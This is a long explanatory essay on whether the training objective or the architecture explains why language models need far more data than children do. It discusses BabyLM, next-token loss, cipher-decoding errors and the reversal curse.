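# Whether the training objective or the architecture explains the differences between human and machine learning

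## The question, and the parts of a learner

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of writing. They then adjust it to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction as many words, and they learn much else from little experience too. Many researchers also think that people generalise better, meaning that what they learn carries over more reliably to situations unlike any they have met.

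Researchers disagree about why humans and machines learn differently. Predicting the next word may be a poor training objective, while the brain learns from many built-in signals such as pain, curiosity and the approval of other people. The brain's architecture may suit learning better than that of current models. A newborn may start with a good deal already in place, the brain may have a better way of changing its connections, or a child's experience may teach more per word than text does. More than one of these could be true.

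### The gap in numbers

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, set rough bounds on how much language people take in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and about 200 million by twenty. Years of steady reading could bring a twenty-year-old's total to 400 million. A child who hears little talk gets around 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five. Frank compared these figures with the training data of two models, GPT-3 at 500 billion tokens and Chinchilla at a trillion. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chinchilla's corpus is about 170,000 times what the five-year-old with little input has heard, and GPT-3's is 1,250 times what the twenty-year-old reader has taken in. Frank therefore estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

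Training sets have since grown. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, against fewer than 100 million words for an American child at the onset of adolescence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models, previewed in 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens; The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger of the two, or about 330,000 tokens for every word a twelve-year-old has heard. With this corpus in place of the older ones, Frank's range runs from just under five to nearly seven orders of magnitude. Tokens are shorter than words, and the corpora include computer code and dozens of languages, but correcting for these differences would hardly change a gap this large.

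However, developers choose the size of a training corpus, and they wanted models to have broad knowledge as well as fluent English. How much text a model needs depends on the task. Frank gives the example of a child with little language input who can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas a model trained on a human-sized amount of text produces, at best, incoherent continuations. The contrast is much weaker on grammar. Wilcox and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer came within a few percentage points of people at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Experimenters also give children simple tasks with plenty of support, but give models complicated ones. Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests used on models despite having read far less.

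### The parts of a learner

To ask what causes the gap, one has to take the learner apart. An apprentice in a restaurant kitchen can illustrate each term.

The **data** are everything the learner receives: the dishes that the apprentice watches, tastes and cooks, or the text that a model reads.

The **objective**, also called the loss function, is the quantity that training pushes the learner to reduce or increase. Two apprentices may cook the same dishes for a year, but if the head chef marks one on speed and the other on taste, they will become different cooks. In next-token prediction, the objective is to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log *p* is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

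**Architecture** means the fixed structure of the learner: its units, their connections and its memory stores. Two cooks with the same training and aims will make different mistakes on a busy evening if one works from written order slips and the other has to remember every order.

The **learning rule** is the procedure that turns errors or rewards into changes in the connections. Most neural networks use a rule that makes small corrections rather than starting over. It replaces each connection strength *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the objective and η is a small step size, so that every connection moves slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

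**Starting weights** are the strengths of the connections before the learning under study begins. An apprentice cook who has spent ten years cooking another cuisine has different starting weights from one who has just left school. What counts as the start depends on which learning is being studied. For a child learning to talk, the starting weights come from evolution and development in the womb. For a teenager learning to drive, they also reflect sixteen years of seeing, walking and avoiding obstacles.

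**Inductive bias** is everything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. Suppose the apprentice sees the chef salt the water for pasta and then for potatoes. "Salt all boiling water" and "salt the water for starchy food" both fit what he saw. When he boils an egg, he would salt the water under the first rule but not the second, and the data don't determine which rule he follows. Architecture, starting weights, learning rule and objective can all affect which generalisation a learner prefers, so inductive bias results from these parts together and can't be changed on its own.

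**Sample efficiency** is how well a learner performs for a given amount of experience, such as how good a cook's soup is after twenty attempts. It doesn't measure the order in which the learner learns things. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, by La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, compares the speech of four children with the output of Pythia-70m, a small research model, at fifteen points in its training. The children favoured "a" before "the", while the model produced "the" first, but all of them ended near an even mix. Some of this difference may come from the method, since the researchers always took the model's most probable next word, which tends to be a very common word early in training. Still, learners can evidently reach similar endpoints in a different order.

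**Generalisation** is performance on cases that differ from those in training, such as how well the apprentice cooks in a stranger's kitchen with a vegetable he has never handled. A learner can be sample-efficient and still generalise poorly, like a cook who masters the house menu in a week but struggles with other dishes.

Frank offers three possible reasons for the human advantage, and each involves different parts of the learner. Innate knowledge of objects and agents would be in the starting weights or the architecture. Sight, sound and touch belong to the data. Conversation with adults, who simplify their speech and respond to the child, changes the data and may also change the objective.

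### What to count as experience

The comparison so far has counted only words, which are a small part of what reaches a child. Samuel Knoche, in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, argues that most of the gap disappears under a fuller count. He starts from a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who multiplied two million optic-nerve fibres by ten bytes a second and concluded that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered more than fifty times as much data as a large text corpus holds. Knoche thinks this estimate is too high, because recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about ten *bits* a second for each fibre, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. That leaves 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the roughly 200 million waking seconds before a child's twelfth birthday. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of real information per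 token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so on this count the child has received about fifteen times as much data as the model.

The answer depends heavily on how sensory input is converted into tokens. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the gap is real. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood, far less than a current model is trained on. Knoche's figure, converted at his own rate of four bits per token, comes to 600 trillion tokens by the age of twelve. The two estimates cover nearly the same input but differ by a factor of at least hundreds, and probably thousands. Neither man has a principled way to decide how much of what a child sees is new information, for example when the child looks at the same living-room wall again.

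People who lack a sense provide a better test than the arithmetic does. People blind from birth are not at an enormous disadvantage outside tasks that call for sight, even though nearly all the raw information that enters a sighted person's brain is visual. Patel and the independent writer Gwern Branwen both make this point, and Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) notes that deaf and blind people's ability to reason about new problems often remains normal. This seems to be strong evidence against raw bandwidth as the explanation, but weaker evidence against the senses in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves about and talks with people who point things out. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than the 200 million words he allots to a hearing adult, which looks doubtful for children whose parents sign to them all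 day.

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable connection strength) in use. The larger of DeepSeek's V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, so training took about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token and about 10²⁵ in total. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the brain. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a middling guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, a child has used 2 × 10²³ by the age of twelve. That is about a fiftieth of the model's total, but nearly 7,000 times as many operations per word heard as the model used per token. Most of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving, so the figure for language alone would be lower. Even so, the child may get by on less data by doing more computation on each example.

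A bigger network is one way to spend more per example, and the human brain, with 100 trillion synapses or more, is far bigger than current models if one synapse counts as one parameter. Patel replies that size cannot close the gap, and his argument rests on a formula. In the work behind the Chinchilla model, researchers at DeepMind found that the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens roughly follows

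*L* = *E* + *p*/*N*^α + *q*/*D*^β,

where *E* is a floor that no model can get below and *p*, *q*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, then α·*p*/*N*^α equals β·*q*/*D*^β. Now let *N* grow without limit. The middle term vanishes, and the model can reach its old loss with less data, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). The published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give about 8.5. An infinitely large model would thus save less than one order of magnitude, out of a gap of at least three.

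In the discussion under *Scaling Hypothesis 2* (2026), the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, Gwern answers that the formula describes one training method. The Chinchilla researchers wanted to make the best use of computing power, with older models and ordinary settings, and had no reason to use less text. Other groups have since cut data needs about tenfold by making repeated passes over the data, penalising large weights more strongly and averaging several models. Both points seem right. Patel has shown that enlarging a model trained by the Chinchilla method will not make it learn like a person. Experiments are needed to find out whether a very large network trained another way would, because a formula fitted to the old method cannot settle that.

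A count of training data can also include or ignore repetition. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has seen 100 million words of distinct text but has had a billion word exposures. Up to about four passes over the same text help a model nearly as much as fresh text would. People also repeat things in memory. The brain replays recent episodes during rest and sleep, and people rehearse conversations and imagine how a plan might go. If replay counts as training, a person's total is larger than any count of the words and sights they have taken in.

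Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, does not accept that this narrows the gap. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from some 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games against an outside simulator to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. Replay also takes up time in people. Someone going over yesterday's argument is hardly attending to what is in front of him, so the replayed experience displaces new input and adds little to the total. Sleep is a partial exception because a sleeper has little input to displace, but eight hours of replay a night at normal speed would raise the total by only half. This argument would fail if unconscious replay ran far faster than real time.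 A commenter raised this possibility with Byrnes, who found it implausible but did not give his reasons there.

The remaining part of a learner is what it has already learned when the task begins. Knoche objects to comparing a teenager's few dozen hours behind the wheel with the billions of miles of data behind self-driving cars, because the teenager is "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run." A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on prior knowledge. The researchers redrew a simple video game to remove the usual cues to what was an object, a ladder or a danger. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the redrawn one. Byrnes accepts the point about life experience, but says no existing general learning program could learn to drive in thirty hours even after the equivalent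 of eighteen years in virtual worlds, reading and watching videos. Knoche forecasts about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving, though nobody has built that system.

Patel raises the same objection about language models. Trained models already have a rich background, yet companies still pay hundreds of specialists to produce examples of each new office skill, which an educated person could learn in one course. A fuller count of what goes into human learning seems to explain this part of the gap least. For the rest, it mostly changes the question. If children learn faster because they see, act and compute more per word, the explanation lies in the data or the architecture, and we still have to find out which.

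### Why no part has a fixed share

In general, the difference between human and machine learning can't be divided into a percentage that comes from the objective and a percentage that comes from the architecture. An invented example shows why. Suppose researchers train four learners on the same data, one for each combination of two architectures and two objectives, and measure each one's error rate on new cases.

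| | Objective X | Objective Y |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 40% | 20% |
| Architecture B | 30% | 18% |

Switching from objective X to objective Y removes 20 points of error under architecture A and 12 under architecture B. Switching from A to B removes 10 points under X and only 2 under Y. Making both changes removes 22 points. Someone who changes the objective first will credit it with 20 of the 22 points, or 91%, while someone who changes the architecture first will credit the objective with 12, or 55%. Both calculations are correct and use the same data. Averaging the two orders gives the objective 16 points and the architecture 6, but this is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't predict the result of any experiment.

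The objective and the architecture overlap because both can provide some of the same abilities. For example, training on objective Y might lead a learner to keep track of who did what to whom, while architecture B might have a memory store that makes this easy anyway. A learner that already has one would then gain less from the other. A commenter under *Scaling Hypothesis 2* argues more generally that architecture, starting weights and training all constrain what a network learns, so each can partly substitute for the others. In other cases, each part might depend on the other to be effective, and changing both would then produce a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

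Comparing people with language models is harder than the comparison in the table, because only two of the four cells are available. A model has its own architecture and objective, a person has a brain and whatever the brain learns from, and nobody can observe a human brain that evolved to predict text. To fill the missing cells, researchers have to build learners that differ in only one part. Even then, a result such as "the new objective removed 20 points" has been shown only for the architecture, data and starting weights used in that experiment. Two settings each for data, objective, architecture, learning rule and starting weights would give 32 cells, and most studies fill two or three.

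Changing one part of a learner can also change another. For example, a child chooses what to look at and what to ask, so the data depend on the learner. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers whether this might account for the entire gap. Gwern doubts it, because the things children choose to learn about do not seem very informative.

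### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is the closest thing to a shared test for such comparisons. Wilcox and colleagues, who include its organisers, wanted models that could bear on an old argument in linguistics. Some linguists hold that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from the data alone, and so must be born with some of it. A network without built-in grammar that learned the same rules would count against this view, but only if it had no more to learn from than a child has. A model that has read trillions of words, very possibly including linguistics textbooks, therefore provides little evidence against it.

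The rules therefore limit the amount of text but let entrants use any objective and any architecture. A model may learn from at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The first year also had a Loose track, which allowed a wider variety of methods. Entrants may assemble their own texts or use the organisers' corpus, whose 100-million-word version contains about 29 million words of speech to and around children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, with adult dialogue making up the rest. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that Strict-Small drew more entries in the first year than the other two tracks combined, and attributes this partly to the low cost of training on so little text.

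Later rounds added other kinds of experience. An image track ran in 2024 and 2025, with a suggested corpus of half plain text and half captions paired with 2.9 million pictures. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *BabyLM Turns 3*, added an interaction track, in which a second model acts as a teacher and may write text for the student or correct its attempts. The student may train on at most 100 million distinct words, including the teacher's, and may not have access to the teacher's weights or its probabilities for each word. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the organisers folded both tracks into the text tracks in 2026 because few teams had entered them and the results had been disappointing. The same round introduced a track for models trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese; the earlier corpora were in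 English.

Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. A model on the leaderboard may be trained on at most 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in any other track, counting every repeat, which usually means ten passes over the corpus. The organisers had noticed in 2024 that entries using more computation tended to score higher. Charpentier and colleagues gave two reasons for a cap: children do not hear all their input repeated tens or hundreds of times, even allowing for memory, and long training favours rich laboratories. Teams must now also submit copies of the model from fixed points during training, so that others can compare its progress with a child's.

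The organisers chose not to cap computation. They thought it unlikely that any entry uses more than a child's brain does, and operations are harder to count than words. A team can therefore use more computation on each word, which is why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adopts the challenge as a benchmark.

The leaderboard needs careful reading as evidence about objective and architecture. Frank considers holding the data constant while comparing architectures an effective design, but he worries that even the best architecture might fail without coherent talk about the here and now. Competing teams want to win, so they often change the objective, the architecture and the choice of texts together, which puts their entries in opposite corners of a table like the one above. The 100-million-word limit is also looser than it looks, because a teacher model may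 have trained on trillions of words, and only the sentences it writes for the student count towards the limit.

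## What next-word prediction rewards, and the errors it leads to

The first and longest stage of a language model's training has one objective, the average of −log *p* described above. Splitting this average into two parts makes it easier to see what it encourages a model to learn.

Take one context, such as "I wrote a". Let *P*(*w*) be the proportion of times that the word *w* follows this context in the kind of text used for training, and let *Q*(*w*) be the probability that the model gives to *w*. The model's average loss in this context, known as the cross-entropy, is

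−Σ *P*(*w*) log *Q*(*w*) = −Σ *P*(*w*) log *P*(*w*) + Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*)].

The term that contains only *P* is the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability, and no model can reduce it. The term that contains both *P* and *Q* is the divergence of the model from the text, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If "I wrote a" continues with "letter" half the time and with "book" and "poem" a quarter of the time each, the entropy is 1.04 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A model that gives each of the three words a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats, of which 0.06 is divergence, the only part that training can remove. In the Chinchilla formula, the floor *E* is an estimate of this entropy, averaged over all contexts.

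In one training step, the model processes a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A program compares these probabilities with the tokens that came next and computes the loss. The learning rule then adjusts the connections so that the model would give those tokens a higher probability on the same passage. A true or sensible continuation lowers the loss only to the extent that people tend to write it.

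### A near miss earns nothing

The loss in next-word prediction depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", and two models each give "Tupelo" a probability of 10%. The first splits the remaining 90% equally between "Memphis" and "Nashville", and the second splits it between "banana" and "although". Both have a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats on that word, though most people would say the first model understands the sentence better.

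The correction to the model also doesn't depend on how reasonable a wrong token is. Language models usually compute a score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − *Q*, and pushes each wrong token's score down in proportion to that token's own *Q*. "Memphis" at 45% therefore gets the same downward push in one model as "banana" at 45% gets in the other.

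Over many sentences, the city-guessing model does have a lower average loss. Suppose the training text also has sentences about a singer born in Memphis and another born in Nashville, and that neither model can tell the three singers apart. The city-guessing model has an average loss of 1.30 nats on the three sentences. If its rival gives "Memphis" and "Nashville" a probability of one in a million each, its average loss is about 10 nats. So while a model doesn't know which city is right, it still learns from the objective that a city name belongs here. Once it can remember each singer's birthplace, it can reduce the loss further by giving the other cities almost no probability.

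The sentence about Elvis comes from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), which compares language models with human readers. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probability for each word with the time readers spend on it. In studies before about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also matched reading times more closely. The relationship reversed with the larger models that followed, because they predict many words far better than readers do.

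Oh and Linzen attribute most of this divergence to memory. A large model retains Elvis's birthplace from its training data, whereas many readers never learned it or have forgotten it. Consistent with this, models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the mismatch is worse in larger models. Models also retain the text they are processing better than people do. In the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each position can draw directly on every earlier word within a long window, and the stored information about those words doesn't decay with time. When a passage repeats, a model can assign nearly 100% probability to each word the second time, while people read it only a little faster than before, much less so than if they remembered it word for word.

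These two causes come from the data and the architecture. Oh and Schuler found earlier that models match reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and other researchers have improved the match by restricting a model's access to earlier words. Neither result required changing the objective. So it seems that a good part of the divergence from readers would remain under a different objective if the new model were still trained on trillions of words and had a perfect short-term memory.

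Oh and Linzen think the objective itself also plays a role. Since the loss rewards only the exact word, they expect models to concentrate probability on one continuation, while people make broader predictions based on meaning. For example, a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still finds any plausible city fairly easy to read. It is a hypothesis that models spread probability less than people do, but it has some indirect support, since artificially flattening a model's probabilities improves its fit to reading times.

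As a remedy, Oh and Linzen propose a loss based on distance. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The new loss would measure how far the model's prediction lies from the vector of the word that came next. If that word is "Tupelo", the loss would be smaller for a prediction close to "Memphis" than for one close to "banana". Oh and Linzen would also make the vectors smaller, so that the model has less room to store details about each city.

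This would probably make a model read more like a person, but if the penalty for confusing Tupelo with Memphis is small, training would do little to teach the model which is right. The loss could also work poorly where a sentence may continue in very different ways. Under squared distance, for example, the best prediction is the average of the possible vectors, and the average of "letter" and "song" may not be close to any sensible word. Oh and Linzen propose the idea as a direction for research and don't report a model trained with it.

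### How people do at the same task

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, which one might not expect if language learning consisted mostly of predicting words. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a web game in which sixty people guessed each token in random extracts of web text and saw the answer after every guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same material, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and did no better than average.

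The players were at some disadvantage because they often had to guess a token that was only a fragment of a word. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap between players and models shrank considerably, though they couldn't tell how much of this came from removing awkward fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models predict well.

Counting correct guesses also ignores how confident a player was. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers made a second game in which players compared two tokens, one from the real text and one from a small model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. In principle, such comparisons are enough to estimate the probability a person gives the correct token *y*. If *h*(*x*) is the person's probability for token *x*, then *h*(*y*) is one divided by the sum of *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)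 over the whole vocabulary, and a sample of likely rivals gives an estimate of that sum. People again did worse than GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher than the guessing game's, because it penalises people heavily for stating probabilities badly, and some players found the scoring hard to follow.

Tiny models could already beat people at next-word prediction in 2022. The comparison is still useful as evidence about what people learn from, but that evidence is weaker than it appears. People's low scores don't show that the brain never trains itself by predicting words. Someone who had trained on that objective all their life would still have seen far less text than GPT-3, so we would expect them to lose. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the related problem that models may win because they store more general knowledge.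 The brain could also be predicting sounds or meanings, or making quick predictions during reading that people can't report as a deliberate guess. Reading times show that readers anticipate words in some way, but not whether they learn language from their prediction errors.

The result is evidence that skill with language differs from skill at next-word prediction. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but predicted text less well. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a model has to spread its probability correctly over all of them. The model must also use part of its capacity on anything that improves its predictions, including features of the text that don't affect whether it makes sense. A model may therefore need some of its extra data to learn things a competent speaker never has to learn.

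### Failures that the objective predicts

A model that has learned the statistics of text might rely on them even where they are irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested predictions based on this idea on five models and eleven tasks. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from those before it.) They work out where a system will fail by looking at the problem that shaped it, much as a biologist might trace human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. For a language model, that problem consists of its objective, its training data and its architecture.

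One of their tasks is to decode a shift cipher, in which the writer has moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A message has only one correct decoding, so how common the decoded sentence is in English should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

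*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

For a cipher, *P*(input | output) should be zero for every output except the correct one. But a neural network's estimates are never that exact, so several candidates have nonzero estimates and *P*(output) affects which one the model chooses. Suppose the coded text fits "their names were chanted" ten times better than "their names were changed", but "changed" is a hundred times more likely in ordinary English. The product of the two probabilities then favours "changed" by ten to one, and the model gives the wrong answer.

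When decoding messages in a shift cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. In tests where one word of an ordinary sentence had been replaced with an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely word more often than they decoded the real one. GPT-4 made this error on a sentence about names being chanted.

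The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is no harder but much rarer. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on every other. Its wrong answers were often fluent. *Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 preprint of the work by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, gives an example with a shift of 12. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of a thousand words correctly in a test from the same paper, so the decoding errors are not explained by it not knowing which letters words contain.

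These predictions were good because they were specific and most people would not have expected them. They are weaker evidence about next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it has met more often. A model trained to fill in missing words might make the same mistakes. The experiments compare tasks and examples within finished models, but don't compare models that differ only in objective. So the results link the errors to learning from the statistics of text, but don't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Claude 3's results also don't quite fit the theory. It did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method of decoding, although it too did best at a shift of 13.

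Reasoning models allow a partial check on whether next-word prediction causes these errors, because developers give them further training that rewards correct answers. If it does, the extra training should reduce the errors without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tests to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it answers. On the cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least likely sentences and 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about as large as GPT-4's.

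The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. A difference reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with *i*. o1 also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer version, than from the first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%).

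This fits the theory fairly well, though OpenAI changed more than the objective and hasn't published the details. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the old bias might survive because the model still writes its working one likely token at a time, and because it may also prefer lines of reasoning that lead to a likely-looking answer. A test of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives slight evidence for the second explanation. While decoding a cipher, R1 repeatedly doubted its answer because it "does not make sense in English", although it did reach the right one. It then failed to encode a text with a shift of three, despite correct working. That was a single trial, but the theory predicts this kind of failure, because an encoded message is about as unlikely a string of letters as a model ever has to write.

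Better instructions help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate prompts that contain a general strategy for a task, and on ciphers the method raised accuracy most for the less common shifts. One possible reason is that the prompts include a rule for letters that run past the end of the alphabet. The models could apparently do more of the task than they did when simply asked. The systems in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be taken as those of current models. The prediction more likely to hold for newer models is that when they make mistakes at all, they will make more of them on unlikely answers and unfamiliar tasks.

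### The reversal curse

In the **reversal curse**, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, a model that learns "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that go from B to A. For example, if every training sentence about the French capital has the form "Paris is the capital of France", the model can learn to answer "Paris is the capital of which country?" and still fail on "What is the capital of France?". Large models seldom make this error about Paris, because their training text contains the fact in both orders, but they can make it with any fact that writers usually state in one order.

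Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that the cause is the order in which the model makes its predictions. Their argument needs only two tokens. The probability of a text that consists of *x*₁ and then *x*₂ can be written in two ways:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *P*(*x*₁) · *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = *P*(*x*₂) · *P*(*x*₁ | *x*₂).

The joint probability of two tokens can be factorised as *P*(*x*₁)*P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) or as *P*(*x*₂)*P*(*x*₁ | *x*₂), and true probabilities satisfy both. Next-token prediction trains a model only on *P*(*x*₁) and *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁). When the model later has to predict *x*₁ from *x*₂, it uses a probability that training never corrected and that may not agree with the others. A text of *D* tokens has *D*! factorisations, one for each order in which the tokens could be revealed, and ordinary training covers one of them.

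In a sense, the model does contain the missing information. An outside program could check how likely the model rates "France" after "*city* is the capital of" for every city in the world, then pick the city with the highest value. The network doesn't carry out this search when someone asks it directly for the capital of France. Kitouni and colleagues give the more practical example of a model that has learned a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's details. The model may reproduce every entry and still give made-up names when someone asks for players of a certain position and nationality.

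To test the explanation, the researchers made up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. They trained models with different objectives on all the pairs and some of the questions about them, then tested the models on the remaining questions in both directions. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100 | 0 |
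| Next-token prediction, with token-by-token reversed copies | 100 | 0 |
| Masked prediction, fixed share of tokens hidden | 21 | 22 |
| Masked prediction, random share of tokens hidden | 100 | 100 |

The reversed copies fail because reversing the tokens of "New York" gives "York New", which doesn't help a model that must produce "New York". Reversing the order of whole names while keeping each name intact does solve the task. Masked prediction lets the model use text on both sides. With a fixed share of hidden tokens, it removes the difference between directions, but the model is poor in both. If only 15% of the tokens are hidden at a time, the model rarely has to recover a long name without seeing part of it. When the share varies at random between none and all, the model has to predict every part of the text from every other part, and both directions work.

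A model could pass this test by wrongly treating every relation as running both ways, so that "Alice likes Bob" implies "Bob likes Alice". Kitouni and colleagues therefore tried chains of three items, in which this shortcut gives wrong answers. A model trained to predict the next token on name-by-name reversals made this mistake in 44% of cases when the reversed text was unmarked, and in none once the researchers added markers. The model trained with random masking also made none.

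On more realistic material the improvement was smaller. Models were trained on biographies of 10,000 invented people, then asked for the name that belonged to a given date of birth. The model trained with next-token prediction scored zero, and the one trained with random masking scored 68%. The second model's score kept rising long after it had become perfect at giving dates for names. One pass over the data apparently teaches less about each direction when the objective covers all of them.

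The explanation by prediction order fits these results well, correctly predicting that token-by-token reversal should fail, that name-by-name reversal should work, and that seeing both sides of a gap should not be enough. However, the researchers gave each objective its own architecture, which could also explain the differences: GPT-2 and Mistral for next-token prediction, BERT for masking at a fixed rate, and a modified GPT for masking at a random rate. In a footnote, they state that they also ran every objective on the modified GPT and got consistent results. This is one of the few cases so far in which a large difference remained when the objective changed but the architecture did not.

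The objective may not be the only cause. Name-by-name reversal of the training data also removes the failure under ordinary next-token prediction, so changing the data can have the same effect as changing the objective. The loss also doesn't prevent a network from learning both directions. A learner that stored the fact as an entry linking Paris to France, and could look it up from either end, would answer both questions after training on one order, because its inductive bias would supply what the objective leaves out. Transformers evidently don't have this bias, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) treats the curse as a limitation of the architecture. Binding here means connecting Paris as the subject of one sentence with Paris as the answer to another.

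Other work leaves open whether the objective or the architecture is responsible. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective and partly to factors at the time of answering. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports that the curse persists when the vectors representing each token are much smaller, but we can infer little from this about a different kind of network. The curse seems to come from combining next-token prediction with a network that doesn't reverse facts unaided. Changing the objective is enough to reduce it, and changing the architecture might be too.

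The reversal curse could make models need more data, because they have to be trained on a fact in each direction someone might ask about it. For a simple relation, this would double the data needed, while the gap between models and children is several orders of magnitude. The factor would be larger for facts with many parts. A later discussion of relational learning covers tests of whether people learn both directions from one sentence.

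### Whether prediction requires knowledge of the world

A counterargument is that next-word prediction is a much richer objective than it looks. What people write depends on the causes, objects and other people in the world they write about, so a model that predicts their words well enough must represent whatever those words depend on. To predict the word after "when she added the acid, the litmus paper turned", for example, a model has to represent how acid affects litmus. In terms of the cross-entropy, the divergence reaches zero only if *Q* equals *P* in every context, including those where *P* depends on arithmetic, chemistry or someone's motives.

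*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) argues that next-word prediction can teach a model how the world changes, although it was not designed to, because text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their results. The model practises different abilities depending on which part it has to predict. If a story gives an action and the next words give its result, the model practises predicting consequences. If the result comes first and the action follows, it practises inferring causes. If a character has a goal and the next words describe what she does about it, the model practises choosing actions. One objective can therefore train several abilities that robotics engineers usually train separately.

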